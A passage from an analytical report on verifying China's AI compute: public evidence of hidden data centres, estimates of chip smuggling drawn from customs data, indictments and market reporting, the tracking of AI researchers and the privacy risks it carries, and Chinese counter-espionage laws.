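About 1.8 million H100e of the total would be inside China. Horinger's estimated 81,000 is less than 5% of that, and ten sites of the same size would still account for less than half. Chip accounts can therefore show that a lot of compute must be somewhere in China, but not where it is or whether anyone is hiding it.

### How the verification studies rate these methods

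Baker and colleagues treat infrared images and suppliers' records, like ordinary satellite images and open-source information, only as supplements. In their scheme, all four would mainly help inspectors decide where to go. Open sources might also reveal the economic, scientific or military effects of a secret AI program, though perhaps only after it had done harm.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for data centers. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 of them, and that the cluster's power use would be too small to reveal it. Data centers are also a poor target for inspectors because more than 80% of the electricity they use goes to work other than AI. Some run classified government networks, and no state would want foreigners to visit those buildings. Chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories.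 Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data center construction, and they think that might be enough for domestic regulation, where the people being checked are less able to hide things.

Both studies assume that a capable state is trying to deceive the searchers. On that assumption, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although the larger ones would be hard to hide. Public searches could therefore support a cap aimed at the largest projects, but not a limit of 16 chips.

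If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, searchers would need to search for hidden facilities only once, when the agreement began. Every chip sold before then adds to the number they would have to find, which Scher and colleagues give as one reason not to wait.

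## Tracing AI chips through customs records, court files and market reporting

The number of smuggled chips is one of the least certain figures in estimates of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That interval is about 1.3 million H100e wide, nearly the compute of xAI's Colossus 2 data center.

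The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers evade these rules by diversion, which means moving export-controlled chips from a lawful buyer to a forbidden one. Diversion usually starts with an ordinary sale, so the chips' movements appear in ordinary business records until someone starts falsifying those records.

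### The records a chip leaves

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and server builders such as Supermicro and Dell install them, often eight to a server. A cloud company or reseller then buys the servers. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes two ways smugglers can exploit this chain. They can set up shell companies in third countries and buy small lots from resellers. Or they can set up a real cloud company, order in bulk from a server builder or chipmaker, and send part of the order on to China. The cloud company is probably the better disguise, because it has a working data center to show visitors.

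| Step | Record | Who can read it | How smugglers defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to a server builder | Sales records, revenue figures | Nvidia and investigators; the public sees only totals | This sale is usually lawful |
| The builder sells servers to a cloud company or reseller | Orders, serial numbers, a certificate naming the end user | The two companies, and the public if a case reaches court | Front companies, false certificates |
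| The servers cross a border | Customs declarations | Customs officers; the public sees totals and, in some countries, single shipments | False labels, such as tea or toys |
| The buyer installs the servers | Inspection reports | Nvidia, the builder, officials | Dummy servers |
| A broker sells them in China | Online listings, tenders, contracts | Often the public | Private sales |

### Customs records and trade with Malaysia

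Customs declarations classify goods by number. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia puts servers under code 8471.50 and separate AI accelerators under 8473.30. These codes also cover many other products, so nobody can tell an AI server from a cheap laptop by the code alone. Analysts have to look for other signs, such as a sudden jump in trade.

Malaysia's imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, jumped like this in 2025. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that the country imported $6.45 billion worth in the first four months of the year, already more than the $4.88 billion for all of 2024. The figures are Taiwanese government data, but the press got them from a post on X.

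Some of the increase may have been a rush to ship before new American rules that traders expected in May. Malaysia was also building many data centers. According to ChinaTalk, one cluster in Johor, which Oracle runs for the Chinese company ByteDance, may be the largest single source of compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting like this is generally legal, so chips can serve Chinese customers without leaving Malaysia.

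Import figures show only what entered Malaysia. To look for chips that left again, analysts can use mirror statistics, which are the exporting and importing countries' separate records of the same trade. Suppose China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in one year, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Smugglers have good reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but less reason to hide anything from Chinese officials, since selling the chips is legal in China. If the missing $3.2 billion were all servers like those in the Supermicro case, at the same prices, it would equal about 180,000 H100e.

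But a gap like this can have innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going. If a factory in Malaysia assembles a server and a trader sells it through Hong Kong, China may count it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia counts it as an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia's figures may also leave out goods that only pass through its free-trade zones. The two countries may use different codes for the same machine, or count it in different months. Import values normally include freight and insurance, though these add far too little to explain a sixfold difference. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. Such a gap would be a good reason to ask for shipping documents, but not an estimate of how much was smuggled.

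### Single shipments and university tenders

C4ADS (2026) searched trade data from Southeast Asia for individual transactions instead of national totals. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 on average, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

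It also searched Chinese government records. Public institutions often publish what they want to buy, who won the contract and at what price, so a researcher can search for the names of restricted chips and look up the seller. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

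A purchase record like this can identify the end user, which trade totals and satellite images cannot, but the volumes are tiny. At $25,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain about 540 chips. With the 56 from the tenders, the total is just over 0.1% of the 466,000 chips Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it covered only six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents. That is surely right, but readers cannot tell from the study how much of the trade it missed. Foreigners are also losing access to some Chinese records.

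### What prosecutors can read

Court files contain private messages that no outside researcher could otherwise lawfully get. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case against three people whom American authorities accuse of trying to buy servers for China through fake customers in Thailand. When one of them drafted a sales pitch in March 2024, another allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." The messages also covered prices in China and ways to deceive the sellers' compliance staff.

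That group allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, but a supplier's compliance checks stopped the sale. A later order for 500 servers also failed. In a Florida case, prosecutors said a fake property company in Tampa had sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stopped two more shipments. A count of every order in court files would therefore include chips that never reached China.

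Court files also come late. A defence lawyer told Gerut that most investigations take years, so the public usually reads about old routes. Until a trial or a guilty plea, the files mostly contain one side's account.

### The Supermicro case

The largest case so far became public in March 2026, when prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two others with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and passed them on to China. According to the indictment, the company could not store or use that many servers.

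Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived inspectors with dummy servers. Patel writes in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) that surveillance footage allegedly shows two of them using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, which they then put on the dummies. If so, even an inspector who checked every serial number could have been deceived.

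The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to the intermediary, and the indictment is less precise about how many reached China. It says that $510 million worth from April and May 2025 went there, and elsewhere that "most" of the servers did. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them reached China.

Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). On December 8, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, and linked the case to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

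Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Before the new charges, the court had scheduled the trial for March 2027. Shao and the other defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, are fugitives, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says that it is cooperating and that the alleged conduct broke its rules.

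### Megaspeed's missing chips

The allegations against Megaspeed began with a gap between the number of Nvidia chips it had imported and the number found at its sites. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company had imported at least 136,000 of the chips since its founding in 2023, as part of $4.6 billion of hardware. When Nvidia inspected the sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for.

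Some of the chips might have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. The subtraction also compares import records with an inspection that may not cover the same dates. The result is still more useful than a gap in national trade figures, because it concerns one company, which could clear itself by showing where the chips are.

Megaspeed immediately denied the report. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes its statement that there was "no evidence" of violations, and that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it. But the Malaysian ministry says it never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, and that it is checking with customs whether they re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).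 In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

Nvidia said that investigators had "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the claims in 2025, but it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June of that year. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two congressional committees in December 2026 that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". The senior Democrat on one committee said that Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, though this concession was about Nvidia's chips in general and not about Megaspeed. According to the committee's Republican majority, Huang did not know or could not recall why Nvidia had stopped selling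 to the company.

The December indictment supports part of the suspicion but does not confirm the figure of 50,000. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed, helped ship them to China and used his own companies to hide who the buyer was. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a summary written with AI tools from the indictment and news reports, adds that Supermicro had paused Megaspeed's orders in February 2025. Liaw then allegedly arranged for a Japanese company to order more than 1,000 servers instead.

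This affects the totals because Epoch AI counted the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases separately. In April 2026 it believed Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and another server builder. If some servers belong to both cases, the list counts them twice. A thousand servers with eight chips each would be 8,000 chips, or 16% of Megaspeed's missing 50,000. But there may be no overlap, since servers ordered by a front company might not appear in Megaspeed's import records.

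### Reporters and prosecutors

The New York Times published its findings on Megaspeed in October 2025 and Bloomberg followed two months later, both well before the December 2026 charges. The public first learned of the suspicions from the press, but officials were already investigating. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American investigators visited Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, four months before the New York Times story.

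Public attention may still have mattered. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's inquiry had stalled. The Justice Department later took it over. Publication can also warn suspects. According to Inquisitr, prosecutors say Liaw sent Shao a screenshot of the October 2025 article, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji.

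Reporters also covered the chip market inside China early. The Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and The Information described chip brokers there in the summer of 2024. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips had entered China in about three months, and it repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers. The report appeared eight months before the first Supermicro charges, but Epoch AI could not tell how many of those servers had come through the defendants. Prosecutors provided the information about the intermediary's role and the alleged dummy servers, as well as most of the detail in the Florida case.

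### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimates total chip smuggling into China in two ways. The diversion estimate starts with chips that left lawful supply chains outside China, and the resale estimate starts with the brokers who sell smuggled chips inside the country. Both cover only hardware physically moved into China, not compute rented abroad.

The diversion list contains twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100e). Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total. The Supermicro figure, half of the total, comes from a single indictment, which outsiders could not have written without the state's power to seize messages and records.

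Epoch AI then corrects the list in both directions. It reduces the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may not have arrived, and increases it because most smuggling probably goes undetected:

Total smuggled = alleged chips × share that holds up ÷ detection rate

A simplified version shows how this works. Epoch AI assumes that between 50% and 100% of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The middle of each range gives 106,000 and 55,500 H100e. With about 30,000 from the smaller cases, the total is roughly 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall, which leaves 153,000. The result then depends on the detection rate:

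| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) | Undetected part (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,377,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 459,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 102,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 38,000 |

Epoch AI's central value for the detection rate is 25%, so about three-quarters of its diversion estimate consists of chips that nobody has reported missing. It based this rate partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It chose a higher rate than those for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a regular smuggler can also reveal earlier shipments. This reasoning is sensible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

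Epoch AI also gives the range's upper bound inconsistently, as 80% in the main text and conclusion but 60% in a note. The note's exact median, 24.5%, fits 60% if the rate follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), because the median is then the square root of 0.10 × 0.60. But 80% fits the published results better. With 80%, the simplified calculation gives a median of about 540,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost the same as Epoch AI's diversion estimate of 530,000 (180,000 to 1.6 million). With 60%, it gives 620,000 (230,000 to 1.7 million). The model therefore probably used 80%, and the note may be left over from an earlier version.

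The estimate is also unstable because it relies on two large cases. If the Supermicro scheme had stayed secret, the same calculation at a 25% detection rate would have given about 274,000 H100e instead of 612,000, even though the number of chips in China would have been the same.

### Counting the sellers

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells, then adds chips that bypass vendors. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through these vendors.

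The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives about 118,000 chips. Dividing by 0.82 gives 144,000. Epoch AI's final figure for 2024, which also draws on the diversion side, is 169,000. A simulation tends to give a higher result than the midpoints because a few very large vendors can raise the total by far more than small ones lower it.

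The vendor numbers come mainly from journalists. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips but spoke to only 11. Some of these sellers may have had nothing in stock. Brokers also sell to one another, so two of them might report the same chips.

Epoch AI had less evidence on the number of vendors in 2025, so it widened its range to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of chips in that period.

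The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines it with the diversion estimate by averaging random draws from the two, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, which Epoch AI attributes to very high draws pulling up the average when both distributions have long upper tails.

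Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors on the two sides are independent. But the two sides share some evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may be the same ones in the Supermicro indictment, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000. Its own interval implies about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000, so "very likely" would be more accurate.

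### Why the estimates agree

CNAS and ChinaTalk have published the main alternatives. The table follows Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets. ChinaTalk calculated the total of 452,000 H100e by adding 312,000 for 2025 to CNAS's 140,000 chips for 2024. It counted each of CNAS's chips as one H100e, so the total is higher than the sum of the two figures above it in the table.

| Period | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
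|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

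The estimates differ more in H100e than in the number of chips because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer chips. It thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's latest generation, each with roughly two and a half times the computing power of an H100.

The three estimates fall in the same range, but this is limited evidence of their accuracy because they share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers and most of its sales volumes from CNAS. All three rely heavily on press reports about the same brokers. If those brokers exaggerated their sales to impress reporters, all three estimates would be too high.

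The estimates also change together when new court cases appear. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro charges became public, and Epoch AI's diversion estimate depends on the same indictment.

CNAS itself found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with a stated stock equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. But it described the data as patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they do not have.

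CNAS has also proposed that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, and that the US government require regular proof as a condition of export. Investigators could then count the chips whose owners failed to respond, instead of guessing how much smuggling they had missed. But the responses would go to companies and the government, and outsiders would see them only if someone published them.

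## Tracking individual AI researchers

Sales records and court files can show where AI chips went, but chips are of little use without people who know how to train models on them, so some analysts track researchers. Most of these analysts want to know whether the United States or China is gaining talent, but some of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would use such tracking to check compliance.

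### Building a career record

AI researchers are fairly easy to track because an academic career depends on being known. A paper normally gives each author's name and employer. OpenAlex, a free research catalogue from the nonprofit OurResearch, groups the papers that seem to come from one person under a single identifier. Analysts list that person's employers in date order and record a move when, for example, a Chinese university follows an American one. CVs, personal websites and LinkedIn profiles fill some of the gaps.

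Analysts also have to decide which country a person or an employer belongs to. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) counts researchers as Chinese if they took their first degree in China, and employers as American if they are headquartered in the United States. Under that rule, a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counts as working for an American institution, even if they have never left China.

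### Chinese names in Latin letters

Papers usually print Chinese names in pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters, without the marks that show tone. A man called 张伟 and a woman called 章薇 both become Wei Zhang. About one person in five in China has the surname Wang, Li or Zhang, so shared names are common, even within one field.

Software that sorts papers by author can split one person into two, which may hide a change of employer, or merge two people into one, which may show a change that never happened. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. In OpenAlex, 87 of the Chinese scholars had more than one identifier, compared with 54 of the Americans.

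Zhao and Chen also searched a commercial database from Clarivate for different people merged under one identifier. They found 40 shared identifiers in the Chinese sample, 5 in the American one and 171 in the European one. They blame pinyin for the Chinese errors, which is plausible but cannot explain the European figure. Their benchmark also relied on AI agents to decide who was who, so it may contain errors too. OpenAlex users still run into the problem. In the forum thread *Significant errors in author information*, Rodrigues Lucca (2026) listed pairs of different people with the same identifier.

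Even a low error rate can badly distort a small flow. Suppose 1,000 researchers work in China and 20 of them came from the United States. Software misses a fifth of the real movers because it has split their records, and it merges 3% of the others with a namesake in America:

Measured movers = real movers × (1 − share missed) + others × share wrongly merged

Measured movers = 20 × 0.8 + 980 × 0.03 ≈ 45

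The measured flow is more than twice the real one, and about 29 of the 45 supposed returnees never left China. If 200 of the 1,000 had really moved, the same error rates would give a count of 184, only 8% too low.

### Where top researchers work

In 2020, MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, published the first widely used count of where AI researchers come from and where they work. It picked 175 papers at random from the 1,428 at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and traced their 675 authors. About 29% came from China, compared with 20% from the United States. But 59% of the authors worked for American institutions and 11% for Chinese ones.

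When MacroPolo repeated the exercise for the 2022 conference, the American share had fallen to 42% and the Chinese share had risen to 28%. According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, people of American or Chinese origin made up 75% of the top researchers at American institutions, up from 58%. These figures are now out of date, since the researchers wrote their papers before ChatGPT came out.

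Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who went to China could reasonably be from 5% to 18%. Still, the result is good evidence against a mass return of established researchers. It does not cover people who never came to the United States, and Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more Chinese researchers now never leave China.

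### DeepSeek's authors

The Chinese company DeepSeek credits its staff by name, so outsiders can study its whole team instead of a sample. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex to look up the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. They updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
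|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

The 197 people credited on DeepSeek's V3 model include 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance, so not all of them are researchers.

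Many of the American careers that the 2025 study attributes to DeepSeek authors are probably not theirs. The study lists Boston Children's Hospital and a health-care company in Florida as current employers, and a charity for infants as a past one. It also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States. *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (Allen, 2025) reports that Liang took both his degrees at Zhejiang University. According to the study, another senior engineer spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an American scientific society. Allen found that this person had studied entirely in China and had been an intern at Microsoft's Asian laboratory. The accounts could both be true, since people can spend time abroad without earning a degree, but it is much more likely that the study confused DeepSeek's staff with other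 people of the same name.

The update gives further reason for doubt. Zegart and Johnston call the 31 people who appear on every paper the "Key Team". The team still has 31 members, who should be the same people, since anyone on all seven papers is also on the first five. Yet the number with only Chinese affiliations fell from 14 in 2025 to 10 in 2026. It is more likely that OpenAlex changed four engineers' records than that all four took posts abroad while working on DeepSeek's models.

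Allen searched by hand for 31 contributors, mainly those DeepSeek labelled as core and those who had left. He found out where 22 of them had studied, and only two had doctorates from outside China. He could not trace the other nine, but searching by hand made him less likely to confuse an engineer with someone else, such as a hospital doctor. If many of the American careers listed in OpenAlex are false, the team is even more home-grown than Zegart and Johnston concluded. Their other conclusion, that American institutions trained people who then took their skills to China, would be considerably weaker.

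### Researchers who stop publishing

Researchers who join a secret project might stop publishing, which could reveal the project to outsiders. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, although Soviet spies in Britain had reported on the bomb project the year before.

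Flyorov had strong evidence because a whole field had gone quiet at once. One AI researcher going quiet is very weak evidence of a secret project, because AI companies keep many results secret for commercial reasons and researchers also stop publishing when they become managers or found start-ups. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 researchers join a secret project and stop publishing, while 10% of the others stop in the same year for ordinary reasons. Only about 9% of the 1,090 who stopped publishing would be in the project.

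Twenty specialists in the same technique all ceasing to publish at the same time would be more suspicious than one doing so, especially if they had all left the same university. An analyst could then look for a common employer. But a government that expected this could tell its researchers to keep publishing minor work.

### From statistics to files on people

Misidentifying a few researchers hardly changes a percentage, but it gives each of them a false career history. Zegart and Johnston's paper includes statistics, but it also names the members of the Key Team and describes where many of them supposedly worked. It describes studying abroad and then returning as a "state-aligned" pattern, although it concedes elsewhere that affiliations are weak evidence of anyone's intentions.

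Several companies sell information on individuals. Strider Technologies, based in Utah, searches papers, patents and Chinese-language documents for people with ties to foreign states. In 2022 it published a report on more than 150 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and later returned to China. Digital Science, a British company, sells a tool that shows whether researchers have written papers with people at institutions that governments consider risky.

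The customers include technology companies, universities and government agencies. American universities that receive a lot of federal research money must run security programs. Since 2023, the Defense Department has checked whether research grant applicants have ties to foreign recruitment programs or to institutions on its lists. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits.

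A buyer can reasonably use such a tool to decide whom to question, but using it to decide whom to reject is much riskier. If the software merged 3% of people with a namesake, as in the example above, a company that screened 1,000 applicants with common Chinese names would link about 30 of them to someone else's career, and few of those rejected as a result would find out why.

Defenders of screening reply that the material is public and the threat is real. Allen found DeepSeek's engineers on LinkedIn, GitHub and social media, and saw no sign that they were hiding anything. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon 2026) cites a September 2025 report in which a US House committee accused the Defense Department of failing to protect research it had funded.

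The strongest example in favor of screening is probably Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working for Chinese start-ups. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Google had learned of his second job after he presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Someone checking public sources might also have found that appearance, which, unlike a degree from a Chinese university, was evidence of wrongdoing.

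### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice started the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. Many of its cases against academics instead concerned whether they had told their universities and funders about ties to China. Guo, Aloe and Hao analysed 77 cases for *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (MIT Technology Review, December 2021). Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted, partly because many of the accused were outside the United States.

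The FBI investigated Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, for suspected links to a Chinese recruitment program. An agent testified that he had started with open sources, using a Google search and a machine translation of a Chinese web page. Hu lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Five months later, the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, the program behind his prosecution, saying that it had created a perception of bias.

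Researchers have measured its effect on scientists who were never suspects. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The most worried scientists may have been the most likely to respond.

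Xie and colleagues followed affiliations on papers and found that about 75% more scientists of Chinese descent also left after the initiative began. Matching errors affect this kind of data, but if the software made them at a steady rate, they would distort the number of departures more than its growth. The pandemic and better jobs in China also encouraged people to go, so the initiative cannot account for the whole increase. The increase is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, in which 87 out of 100 stayed, because departures can nearly double and still involve a small minority.

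### Public data under European law

In the European Union (EU), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is public, such as a name on a paper. Anyone who compiles such information needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own, and must normally tell the person within a month. The GDPR can also apply to a company outside the EU that monitors people's behaviour there. Information on ethnic origin has extra protection, so using software to guess origin from surnames risks breaking the law.

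In 2019, Poland's data protection regulator fined Bisnode, a business information company, about €220,000 for breaching the duty to tell people that it had collected their data. Bisnode had taken data on millions of people from public registers but had told only those whose email addresses it had. Of the roughly 90,000 people it contacted, more than 12,000 objected. A court later ordered the regulator to reconsider the amount of the fine, but agreed that Bisnode should have informed people who were still in business.

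Scholars and journalists have more freedom. Researchers need not contact everyone if that would take disproportionate effort, provided they have safeguards such as removing names where they can. Member states must also make exemptions for journalism and academic expression, which vary by country. The regulation's preamble says that statistical results should not be used to support decisions about any particular person, and MacroPolo's percentages fit that description well. A company selling files on job applicants would struggle to claim any of these exemptions.

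The United States has no general law of this kind. Its Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers who buy a background report on an applicant to get the applicant's permission first and to show them a copy before acting on it. That gives someone with a common name a chance to object, but it may not help a scientist who is turned down for a grant.

### China's restrictions on travel

A published list of important engineers may attract recruiters, and strangers could use it to harass the people on it. Allen notes that after DeepSeek's success, an American policy analyst proposed to "steal their best engineers". The Chinese government also has a reason to know who these engineers are, because it wants to keep them.

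In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* (2026) reported that officials chose people based on their importance to national technology priorities, not just their job titles. Earlier restrictions had mainly covered state companies, sensitive research and some leading academics.

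By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, adds that the rule was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted person's family. Officials were concerned partly because the American company Meta had bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing forced Meta to undo the deal, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

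China's new border rules, in force since September 15, 2026, also let officials bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. People who return after committing illegal acts abroad that harm national security or interests can lose the right to leave for six months to three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026).

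The Chinese government can get the names of DeepSeek's staff from the company, so it did not need a Californian think tank to identify them. A foreign study could still harm an engineer by confusing them with a namesake who has American ties. The employer would have no record of those ties, and the security services might question the engineer about them. The travel restrictions also make researchers harder to track from abroad. An engineer who stops appearing at foreign conferences may have joined a secret project or may simply not have received permission to travel.

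## Chinese counter-espionage and data laws

China's travel restrictions limit the knowledge that AI engineers can take abroad. Other laws cover documents, data and measurements. Depending on the law, officials can punish the investigator who collects this material, the person in China who supplies it, or the company that sells it.

### What the laws cover

The best known of these laws is the Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature revised in April 2023. According to Morgan Lewis' *China's New 'Anti-Espionage Law' Raises Complex Compliance Issues for Multinational Corporations* (2023), the revision widened the definition of espionage and gave security agencies extensive powers to investigate it. The law used to protect state secrets and intelligence, and now also protects any other documents, data or items related to national security, without defining the terms. A bulletin from the American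 government's counterintelligence center (NCSC, 2023) warned that this wording could cover anything.

Buying protected material for any foreign organisation can count as espionage, so a think tank that paid an engineer for a data center's wiring plan might be breaking the law. Serious cases fall under the Criminal Law, where the sentence for supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreigners is usually five to ten years in prison but can be life. China's Supreme People's Court has interpreted "intelligence" as security matters that are not public, or that under the rules should not be, so even a tender notice that an official published by mistake might count as intelligence.

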